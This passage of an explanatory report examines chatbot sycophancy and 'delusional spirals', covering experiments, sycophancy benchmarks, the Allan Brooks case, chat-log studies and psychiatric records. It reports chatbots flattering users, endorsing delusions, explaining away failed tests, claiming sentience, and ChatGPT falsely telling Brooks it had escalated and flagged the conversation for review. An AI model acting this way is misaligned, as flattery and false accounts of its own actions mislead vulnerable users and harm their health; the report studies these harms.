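The researchers then required the chatbot to report evidence accurately, but let it choose which piece to mention. This reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. The chance that at least one of two pieces of evidence points the wrong way is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. So when the user voices the false claim, a flattering chatbot that cannot lie can usually support it with accurately reported evidence. An impartial chatbot would mention misleading evidence only 40% of the time.

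Warning users also helped but didn't solve the problem. They knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to judge from its replies how sycophantic it was. They had far fewer spirals, but still significantly more than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the rate fell, because heavy flattery is easy to spot. When Chandra and colleagues combined the ban and the warning, spirals were still more common than the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. Warned users were worse off with a flattering chatbot that told the truth than with one that lied, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

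These results show that sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, which is a good reason not to treat the victims as fools. They are weak evidence of how often it misleads real people. The simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot. She cannot run the code, ask a mathematician or notice that her friends look worried, and she does not lose sleep or become manic. The researchers use 50% to 70% as a rough real-world value for π, based on a test called SycEval. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that SycEval changes the timing and strength of the user's objections together, which makes its figures hard to interpret.

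### What flattering advice does to people

Experiments with real people have mostly concerned everyday advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all of them posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one post by someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

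The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined that they were in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where feeling right increased by 62% and 43% and willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%.

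Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Telling them that the advice came from an AI did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, so the effect of the criticism may explain some of the difference. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that had no chat, and their results are more reassuring. They asked 1,500 participants which way they leaned on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some participants then consulted a chatbot, which mostly offered arguments for the user's own side. Even so, chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than people without a chatbot, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249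 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. A version of the chatbot instructed to flatter users lost this benefit, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot.

Participants also found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to contradict the earlier finding. Both findings can be true if people prefer agreement to criticism but tire of excessive flattery.

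None of these people spent weeks on a grand theory of their own. In the decision tasks, the chatbot could supply facts and arguments that the participants had overlooked, and these seem to have outweighed its slant. It is much less clear that they would do so when the user is the main source of the idea. Longer exposure may also have other effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) covers five studies with 3,075 participants, one of them lasting three weeks, and reports that sycophantic chatbots changed how people approached their closest relationships.

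### How much current models agree

Sycophancy now varies widely between models. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models given no personal information about the user wrongly agreed between 0.2% and 48% of the time. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including several of the leading ones as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024.

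Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, offer a more precise measure. They wrote over 11,000 messages about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one but giving no new evidence. Other models then estimated the probability that each message and each answer implied. The score is the slope *β*, multiplied by 100, in

log-odds of the answer = *α* + *β* × log-odds of the message,

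where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). A score of 0 means that the user's opinion makes no difference. With a score of 28, a user who moves from 50% to 90% confidence moves the answer from 50% to about 65%. With a score of 70, the answer moves to about 82%.

| Model, August 2026 | Score when the user asks a question | Score when the user sets a task |
|---|---|---|
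| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models in the study deferred more when the user set a task, even though the study counted only tasks in which accuracy clearly mattered. This matters in cases that involve code. If a user says "write the program that applies my theory" instead of asking "does my theory work?", the model may just write it, and a long, professional-looking program can easily feel like confirmation.

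Average scores can also hide the worst cases. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares questions that a model answers consistently with questions on which its repeated answers split almost evenly. Across ten models, a fairly confident opinion from the user shifted answers to the evenly split questions by about 40 percentage points more than answers to the consistent ones. A model may well have no settled answer about a vague and ambitious idea, such as a design for an artificial brain.

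The Pander Score tests only one message at a time. A model that resists a single confident message may still give way over hundreds of them.

### When agreement is right

Warmth and encouragement are useful. A beginner who hears only about the faults in a first program may give up programming, and a grieving person rarely needs a correction. Users are also often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count it as an error when a model strongly challenges a valid claim. A chatbot should also give up a wrong answer when a user objects to it. Botas and colleagues warn that a model could get an excellent score by being rigid and ignoring even good new evidence.

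Constant contradiction would not even protect people from false beliefs. If a chatbot criticised 90% of bad ideas and 80% of good ones, its criticism would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. That would lower the chance that an idea is good only from 50% to 47%. Users would soon learn, correctly, to ignore the criticism.

A chatbot can be kind without being inaccurate, at least in a single answer. Cheng and colleagues gave some participants warm, human-sounding replies and others neutral ones. Participants' judgement was affected by whether the advice endorsed what they had done, but the tone made no significant difference to the size of that effect. Keeping kindness separate from inaccuracy is harder in training. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

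A chatbot can often help someone without accepting everything they believe. In one test by Botas and colleagues, a user wanted text for a sign that included an exaggerated health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign and corrected the number.

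## How a long conversation turns an idea into a shared project

A single flattering answer probably does little harm if the person then closes the window. In the cases that reach the newspapers, the user kept talking to the chatbot for days or weeks, and by the end his original idea had become a project with a name, a plan and a lot of supporting text, most of it written by the chatbot.

### The loop

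Take an invented example. A man writes to a chatbot that prime numbers seem to him to have a rhythm, like music. Four steps can turn this remark into a theory:

1. The user proposes the idea, usually in vague terms.
2. The chatbot elaborates it. It might call the idea "prime resonance", supply a formula, mention a real branch of mathematics that sounds related, and suggest a use.
3. The software adds both messages to the context.
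4. The user responds to the improved version, perhaps by asking whether prime resonance could break encryption. The chatbot answers from a context in which prime resonance already has a name and a formula.

The steps then repeat with a larger idea. If *c*ₙ is the context before the *n*th exchange, *u*ₙ is the user's message and *y*ₙ is the reply, then

*c*ₙ₊₁ = *c*ₙ + *u*ₙ + *y*ₙ,

where the plus signs mean joining the texts end to end. Whatever the chatbot makes up in one reply becomes part of the material for later ones.

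None of these steps requires anyone to check the theory. In most documents, a term defined on one page and used on the next refers to something real, and a text that has discussed prime resonance seriously for forty pages rarely goes on to call it nonsense. A model that has learned to continue text will tend to keep treating the theory as real, and its trained tendency to agree makes this more likely. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models, has said that in long conversations a chatbot can have difficulty recognising that it has wandered into absurd territory and correcting course, according to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025).

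The user may contribute very little of the theory. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. One had asked for mind-blowing insights about philosophy, mind and reality. The chatbot came up with "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then helped develop. Another came to believe in an invention for seeing into the future that was based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics.

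A longer conversation might seem to give the chatbot more chances to object. Suppose that it has a 5% chance of challenging a bad idea in any one reply. If that chance never changed, the probability of at least one challenge in 100 replies would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

But if each reply that accepts the idea makes a challenge in the next one a tenth less likely, the chance falls from 5% to 4.5%, then to 4.05%, and so on. The probability of at least one challenge in 100 replies is then only about 40%, and another thousand replies would barely raise it. These figures are made up, but they show how a chatbot that would probably have objected eventually may never do so if its own earlier replies make it less likely to object.

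### What keeps the loop going

A persona makes the chatbot a colleague to the user. One person in the study by Moore and colleagues thanked the chatbot for being the "best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for", and it replied that it was proud to have walked this path with the user. Once the user sees the chatbot as a partner, rejecting the theory also means falling out with it. The persona also affects the model, which is likely to keep playing an eager collaborator after doing so for 300 messages.

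A new chat would normally interrupt the loop, but saved memory can bring back some of the old text, and users also copy it over themselves. One participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, and it wrote one describing the persona as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted the message into several conversations, revising it between uses. The chatbot, which was following instructions it had largely written itself, then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

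Even within one chat, the software has to drop or shorten old text when the conversation exceeds the context's maximum length. A doubt that the user expressed once, on the first day, can easily disappear, while the theory's name will remain because it is in almost every message.

Invented results do more damage than praise does. If a chatbot says a simulation has confirmed the user's theory when no simulation was run, the next reply can discuss what the confirmation means. The user has no reason to ask again whether the theory is true, because it seems to have been tested.

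Chatbots also often end a reply by offering to do something else. In one log, the chatbot suggested exploring an idea further because it was "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". The user only has to type "yes", which enters the context as another sign of agreement. An offer can also shift the conversation from whether the idea is true to what to do with it, such as building a prototype or writing to investors.

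A chatbot can keep replying long after a human collaborator would have gone to bed. *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, Wong's article for The Atlantic, mentions a lawsuit that describes ChatGPT answering 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes.

### Why working code can seem to confirm a theory

Alary wrote code for days at a time. When a program runs, that shows only that the computer could carry out the instructions, but it can be more convincing than any amount of praise because it isn't flattery.

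Suppose the man with the theory of prime resonance asks for a program that applies his formula to every number up to a million and draws an attractive graph. The code has no mistakes and the graph is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the formula has anything to do with prime numbers, because the program never compares the formula with anything. Similarly, a simulated levitation beam will lift an object if the simulation's author has typed in an upward force. Names can also mislead, as when a program for an artificial brain has a part labelled "awareness" that might produce the number 0.93 without measuring anything.

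A real test is one that the idea could fail. If prime resonance can identify primes, the program should sort a thousand unfamiliar numbers into primes and non-primes, and someone can count the errors. Claims about encryption are even easier to test. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on how hard it is to find the two primes that multiply to make a very large number. A stranger can supply such a number, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Splitting a small number such as 3,233 into 53 × 61 doesn't show that a program can break encryption, because a laptop can do the same at once by trying every possible divisor.

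A chatbot that writes both the program and its tests creates a further problem. A software test usually compares the program's output with an expected value. If the chatbot calculates that value from the theory, a program that matches the theory will pass even when the theory is wrong.

A failed test may not end the project. Moore and colleagues give an example in which a first run did not produce the factor the user was looking for. The chatbot replied that this did not make the idea wrong, and that the two of them were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification". The user is no longer testing the theory if a success counts as support for it and a failure only means that the work is at an early stage.

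### Allan Brooks's three weeks

Allan Brooks's case is the best comparison with Alary's because it also concerned mathematics and outsiders have read the transcript. Brooks told NPR, in the story on Michigan Public, that he had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions, such as whether his dog would die after eating shepherd's pie. According to Milton, 6 May 2025 began as an ordinary day, with Brooks on the couch at home in Cobourg, Ontario, beside his eight-year-old son. He asked ChatGPT about pi, and the conversation grew into a discussion of mathematics and reality. ChatGPT soon told him that he was creating a new framework. He told CP24 that the chatbot had begun to "plant the seeds that I was a genius" from the beginning.

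Brooks then came to believe that his formula could be used to crack the encryption protecting global payments, communicate with animals and build a levitation machine, according to Canadian Lawyer. Hill and Freedman (2025), who analysed the conversation for the New York Times, also mention a force-field vest. These ideas are far removed from pi, but each is easier to accept if the previous one seems secure. A formula that describes reality might well describe codes, and if it can break codes it is dangerous, so somebody ought to warn the authorities. With ChatGPT's encouragement, Brooks contacted computer security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency.

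The conversation took about 300 hours over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs* that Brooks went without food and sleep to continue it. Brooks wrote 90,000 words, about the length of a novel. The whole conversation ran to more than a million words, so ChatGPT must have written at least ten words for every one of his. Most of the text that Brooks read and that the model worked from was therefore ChatGPT's earlier output.

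Alary's many requests for a reality check became part of the same conversation. Jutla and colleagues report that when he wrote "You're not just hyping me up, right?", ChatGPT answered that it was reflecting the "scope, coherence, and originality of what you've built". Another reply told him that he was exhausted but not insane, and that he was suffering from "impact trauma" rather than a delusion. This was worse than simple reassurance because exhaustion might have warned him that something was wrong, but the chatbot presented it as a result of his discovery.

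A more recent case has the same feature. Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026, told ChatGPT he was worried he was being delusional, but his logs show that it persisted, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026).

Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks stop believing in his theory. Gemini had an advantage because its context contained none of ChatGPT's three weeks of replies, except what Brooks pasted in. It was also a different model, so it was less likely to repeat ChatGPT's mistakes. Still, a second chatbot can't be relied on to help. If someone presents the theory to it as an established discovery and asks for help with the next stage, the same loop may start again.

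ChatGPT kept inventing things after Brooks realised what was happening. He wanted OpenAI to know about the conversation, and ChatGPT told him it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked for proof, it wrote that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes further messages claiming that ChatGPT had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was awaiting human review, but ChatGPT had no ability to do any of this.

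Steven Adler, a former safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, found these messages so convincing that he wondered whether the company had added the feature since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. Brooks could not find out so easily. He wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and enclosing excerpts, but Adler says the replies were largely generic and included advice on personalisation settings. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

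### How Adler measured the agreement

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab developed a set of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to study emotional well-being in ChatGPT. They released them publicly in March 2025, two months before Brooks's crisis. Adler ran some of these classifiers on parts of the transcript. In one sample of 200 messages, they labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (2025).

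Futurism reports these percentages as if they covered all of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but they come from a sample of 200. If Adler drew the sample at random, the 85% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. If he took it from one intense stretch, the percentages could be misleading. Agreement is also not always a fault, and the same classifiers would presumably find plenty of it in an ordinary conversation about a recipe. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for a chatbot telling someone how unique he is in nine out of ten messages.

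Adler ran the classifiers months after the conversation, so his results show what OpenAI could have detected in May 2025. They do not show that anyone received a warning at the time and ignored it. OpenAI had called its work with MIT a first step and had not committed to using the classifiers in practice.

### The chat logs of 19 users

The study by Moore and colleagues covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Nine of the users had developed new pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One user became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, while the chatbot compared them to geniuses.

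The researchers first read the logs and listed 28 codes, each describing something a user or a chatbot might do in a message. They then had a Gemini model read every message, together with the three before it, and score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes, but some needed a 9. To check the model, the researchers coded 560 messages by hand. The model agreed with the majority of the human coders 77.9% of the time. Most of its errors were false alarms, so the rates below are more likely to be too high than too low.

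| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, averaged over users | Flagged messages in the check that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied feelings or sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
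| Explained away contrary evidence | 2.7% | None in the check |

The figure for sentience is fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance is not, because the human coders rejected most of the flags they checked and often disagreed among themselves. If only 4 in 13 flags are right, the true rate would be nearer 12% than 37.5%, although 13 messages are too few to be confident. Even 12% would be about one message in eight, which is more often than people are usually told that they are doing something historic.

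Moore and colleagues also looked at what went with longer conversations. For each code they fitted

log(messages remaining) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x* + *β*₂*f*,

where *x* is 1 if a message has the code and 0 if it does not, and *f* is the fraction of the conversation already completed. The quantity e^*β*₁ then compares the number of messages still to come after messages with and without the code. It was more than 2 when either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 1.5 when the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Claims of grand significance also went with longer conversations.

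The researchers compared messages at the same relative position in each conversation, so their result mainly shows that declarations of love and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages there are 500 left, and halfway through one of 100 there are 50 left, whatever anybody has just written. Such messages may prolong a conversation, or they may simply come up if people talk for long enough. The researchers accept that either is possible.

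The researchers recruited some participants through a survey, which they advertised through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, the support organisation that Alary joined, and journalists referred some whose stories they had investigated. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the percentages describe only conversations that did, and there is no comparison group of ordinary users. Some participants had also appeared in prominent news stories, so the study and the press coverage are not fully independent evidence.

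Where the logs recorded the model, 81% of messages came from conversations with GPT-4o and 11.8% from conversations with its successor, GPT-5. The messages from GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusional content, though there was too little data to compare the two models.

### Tests with simulated users

Chat logs reveal what happened to particular people, but researchers cannot rerun a person's breakdown with a different chatbot. In Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, a team mostly from the MIT Media Lab used simulated users instead. They took 18 publicly reported cases, three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, GPT-5 wrote five variations for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, which gave

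18 × 24 × 5 = 2,160

scenarios. GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages, which became more alarming in stages based on clinical models of how each condition develops. The researchers sent these messages to four chatbot models, and a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm less likely, more likely or neither.

| Model | Replies that helped, averaged over the six conditions | Replies that helped in a difficult group, mainly psychosis | Replies that made things worse in that group |
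|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 86.7% | 78.8% | 19.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 57.2% | 28.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 43.8% | 20.2% | 45.0% |
| Euryale (Sao10K, for role play) | 25.8% | 12.9% | 69.9% |

Outcomes varied far more between models than between simulated users, whose age, gender and income together explained only about 3% of the variation. The models handled the early stages worse than most later ones, apparently because explicit distress is easier to recognise. This is discouraging for cases like Alary's and Brooks's, in which the early messages would have looked like enthusiasm for mathematics.

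The obvious objection is that simulated users are not people. Wong describes the method as chatbots talking with chatbots, and reports that Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, knows this sounds absurd but defends it as a first step in the absence of better data and high-quality human studies. That is a fair defence of running the experiment, but its design has a more specific weakness. GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the simulated user got steadily worse whatever the chatbot replied. The model being tested could build on its own earlier replies, but a sensible reply could not calm the user, nor could a flattering one give him a new idea.

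The judge also evaluated each exchange without the conversation before it, so it could miss when a harmless-looking reply was, say, the fiftieth endorsement of the same false idea. Since OpenAI models wrote the messages and judged the answers, GPT-5's lead of almost 30 points over the next model may be somewhat exaggerated, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

The McGill University article describes another test, in which researchers gave eight models 16 scenarios of 12 turns each. In one scenario, they showed Gemini subtle signs of delusion, then said they were going to the tallest building to share their message with the world. Gemini wished them "profound clarity" and did not recognise a possible emergency. Any one of those messages might have seemed merely odd, and the danger was clear only from the whole conversation.

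Twelve turns is short compared with Brooks's 300 hours, and companies have since replaced the models in both tests. A better test would use a simulated user who responds to what the chatbot writes, run for hundreds of turns, and measure whether the chatbot becomes less likely to object.

### Which parts are known for Alary

Alary's conversations are not public, so much of the loop is an inference in his case.

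| Part of the loop | Reported for Alary | Evidence from other cases |
|---|---|---|
| A modest start | He was "messing with math" | Brooks asked about pi |
| The chatbot enlarges the idea | It helped with the work, but none of its replies are public | Brooks's transcript; "Stillness Wave Theory" |
| A persona | He named the chatbot Aimee | Brooks's "Lawrence" |
| Saved memory or pasted text | Nothing | A user pasted a persona into new chats |
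| Invented results | Nothing | ChatGPT's false reports to OpenAI |
| Offers of a next task | Nothing | Offers in the logs of Moore and colleagues |
| Code as confirmation | He coded for days, but it is unclear whether the code ran | A chatbot explained away a failed run |
| Requests for a reality check | Nothing | Brooks, more than fifty reassurances |
| Taking the idea to outsiders | He emailed his colleagues and dealt with an investor | Brooks contacted government agencies |
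| A way out | He deleted the chatbot in hospital, according to Вечерняя Москва | Brooks consulted Gemini |

The chatbot probably enlarged Alary's idea. With its help, he went from equations to a project that he thought could change the world, and chatbots ordinarily elaborate on users' ideas. There is much less reason to assume that it invented test results or discouraged him from trusting other people. Some users' chatbots did those things, but nobody has reported that Alary's did.

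It is also unclear how much of the escalation came from the chatbot rather than from Alary. A man who is becoming manic may write all night, see connections everywhere and ask for ever larger plans. If the chatbot only went along with him, the transcript would look much like one in which it had encouraged him to go further. Message timestamps would help show whether he stopped sleeping before or after the claims became grand.

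## Whether the chatbot causes the illness, and who is at risk

A chatbot can enlarge a false belief without having caused the illness behind it. When someone uses a chatbot heavily and becomes psychotic or manic, there are three main explanations:

1. The chatbot started an illness that would not otherwise have occurred.
2. The chatbot triggered or worsened an illness to which the person was already vulnerable, for instance because of earlier episodes or a family history.
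3. The illness was already under way and drove the heavy chatbot use.

| | Chatbot starts a new illness | Chatbot acts on a vulnerability | Illness drives the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| State before the heavy use | Well, with no unusual risk | At higher risk, or already somewhat ill | Already becoming ill |
| Who falls ill | Heavy users of all kinds | Mostly heavy users with known risk factors | People who would have fallen ill anyway |
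| Effect of making the chatbot less agreeable | Fewer cases | Fewer or milder cases among people at risk | As many cases, perhaps with different delusions |
| Effect on the total number of cases as chatbots spread | It rises | It rises, or people fall ill sooner | None |

More than one explanation can be true of the same person, because an illness can cause heavy chatbot use and the chatbot can still do harm. Someone in the early stages of mania might turn to a chatbot because he is full of ideas at two in the morning. If the chatbot then endorses the ideas and keeps him awake, the mania gets worse.

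It is also hard to distinguish a new illness from an existing vulnerability. After someone has become psychotic, anyone can say that he must have been vulnerable, and nothing could prove the claim wrong. Researchers can test it only by assessing people's risk before they fall ill. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor told Scientific American that AI "can spark the downward spiral" but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. That is plausible, but doctors have no biological test for those conditions.

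### Why sleep and mania obscure the order of events

Knowing whether the heavy use or the illness came first would help in choosing between these explanations, but mania makes this unusually hard to establish. A person who is becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and has more ideas, and a chatbot will reply at any hour. Losing sleep can also bring on mania in someone prone to it. A man who types until dawn every night for a week may be losing sleep because of the chatbot, using the chatbot because he cannot sleep, or both.

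Families also tend to date an illness from the first alarming thing the person said. Suppose a woman starts a project with a chatbot on Monday, is sleeping four hours a night by Thursday and announces a world-changing discovery on Sunday. Her family will probably say that she fell ill on Sunday, after six days of heavy use. But the mania may have begun the weekend before she started using the chatbot, as a slightly better mood and a little less sleep, which few people would notice or worry about.

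In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard suggests that agreeing with false beliefs is probably not the main way a chatbot could bring on mania. He proposes four other routes: the chatbot might lift the user's mood and self-esteem, keep up with racing thoughts and talkativeness, feed a heightened interest in sex, or deprive the user of sleep. All four are plausible, but each involves something that is also a symptom of mania, so you could not tell from a record of a patient being elated, talkative and awake all night whether the chatbot was the cause.

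The case of Ms. A, who believed that her dead brother had left a digital persona, presents the same difficulty. According to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*, she had been awake for 36 hours when she began using GPT-4o. A table of reported cases in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) adds that she had recently gone back to taking stimulants. The same table lists severe sleep deprivation and more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours as things that destabilised a 30-year-old with no earlier psychiatric incidents. Sending that many messages in two days leaves little time for sleep, but the lack of sleep could be a symptom of the illness as easily as a cause.

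### The student who became manic

The best clinical evidence that a chatbot can start a new illness is a case Østergaard and Klaus Munkholm published in August 2026. The patient was the student with no personal or family history of mental illness who became manic over eight weeks of intense use. After getting help with his thesis, he asked ChatGPT for advice on self-development, and it then consistently reinforced his delusions.

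His increasingly erratic behaviour led him to a psychiatric ward, where doctors found no history of physical illness or drug use, and a physical examination showed no current disorder. Seven months after leaving, he was well and working full-time. Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions.

The case makes several other explanations less likely, including drugs, physical illness and a relapse of an earlier disorder. It also shows that someone without the usual warning signs can become seriously ill during heavy chatbot use, so asking users about their psychiatric history would not identify everyone at risk.

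It cannot show what would have happened to him without ChatGPT. Everyone with bipolar disorder, an illness that causes episodes of mania and usually of depression, has a first episode with no history of mania before it. That episode often comes in a person's twenties, and many patients have no close relative with the disorder. Writing a thesis is also stressful and can make a student lose sleep with or without a chatbot.

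His recovery is encouraging, but seven months is too short to settle the matter either. Manic episodes usually end, and people with bipolar disorder can be well for years between them. If he has another episode without using a chatbot, an underlying disorder will look more likely. Decades of good health would point towards ChatGPT or some other passing cause.

Doctors who suspect that a drug has caused a symptom check whether it goes away when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts it. Ms. A's case comes closest to such a test. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of research on AI-associated delusions, note that she relapsed after she had stopped taking antipsychotic medication and gone back to the chatbot. But the relapse also followed another period of poor sleep, this time because of air travel, so it had three possible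 causes and is little help in judging any of them.

### Cases in which something else came first

Some published cases fit the other explanations better. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of severe insomnia, rapid speech and grandiose beliefs. His symptoms had begun after he took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. During that week he talked at length with ChatGPT, which reportedly affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and played down the possibility that he was manic. The drugs are enough to explain the onset, but the chatbot may have strengthened his beliefs and made medical advice harder for him to accept.

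In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water for fear of "dissolving the messages". Doctors had diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and treated him for six weeks before his parents reported that he was growing more secretive. By then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His illness came before this heavy use, although the chatbot could have made it harder to treat.

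Case reports like these show what is possible, but doctors tend to write up unusual patients, so health records are better for learning what is typical.

### What health records show

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the December 2022 to April 2026 notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The researchers looked for AI-related words, kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes by hand.

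They found 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients. In six, AI had become the subject of the delusions. They judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people.

This seems to favour the explanation based on vulnerability. But the researchers had no category for patients whose illness had led them to use the chatbot, so the count of 18 is not evidence against that possibility. They also had to rely on whatever clinicians had written down.

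Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use, such as looking for recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, clinicians may ask new patients more questions about recent events, and so hear about the chatbot more often.

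Someone having a first psychotic episode may already have a history of mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Østergaard's student, who had no psychiatric history, seems unusual by comparison.

A Danish study had similar results. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Østergaard's group screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 of the 38, but the records also showed suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Østergaard called the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg", since nobody had routinely asked patients about chatbots. The study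 could not show that chatbots had caused the harm, but Østergaard thought it was enough to urge caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

### Who reports being harmed

Psychiatric records leave out people who never see a psychiatrist. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, the support organisation that Alary joined. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners or friends wrote the other 90. Pairs of clinicians read each report and found delusions in 102.

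Many of the people described in the reports had a history of mental illness, but few had a known history of psychosis. The clinicians recorded a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32.4% of the reports and a previous psychotic disorder in 5.9%. These percentages are probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people who reported their own experience, 54.7% had a previous psychiatric diagnosis and 8.4% had a previous psychotic disorder.

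The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% of the reports, but they often disagreed about this. Their agreement score was 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only 15.7% of the reports mentioned lost sleep, but the form for relatives had no question about it, so the true figure could be much higher.

The reports come from people who already believed that a chatbot had done harm. Someone who had a psychotic episode and blamed it on cannabis or a divorce would have had no reason to write in, even if he also talked to ChatGPT every night. Morrin and colleagues treat the reports as an early warning and make no claim about cause.

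### Design features that may reinforce delusions

Augustin and colleagues propose a way in which a chatbot's design could contribute, which they call an "amplification spiral". It has three parts:

- Linguistic alignment: the chatbot picks up the user's words and style. This can build trust even when the chatbot isn't agreeing with anything.
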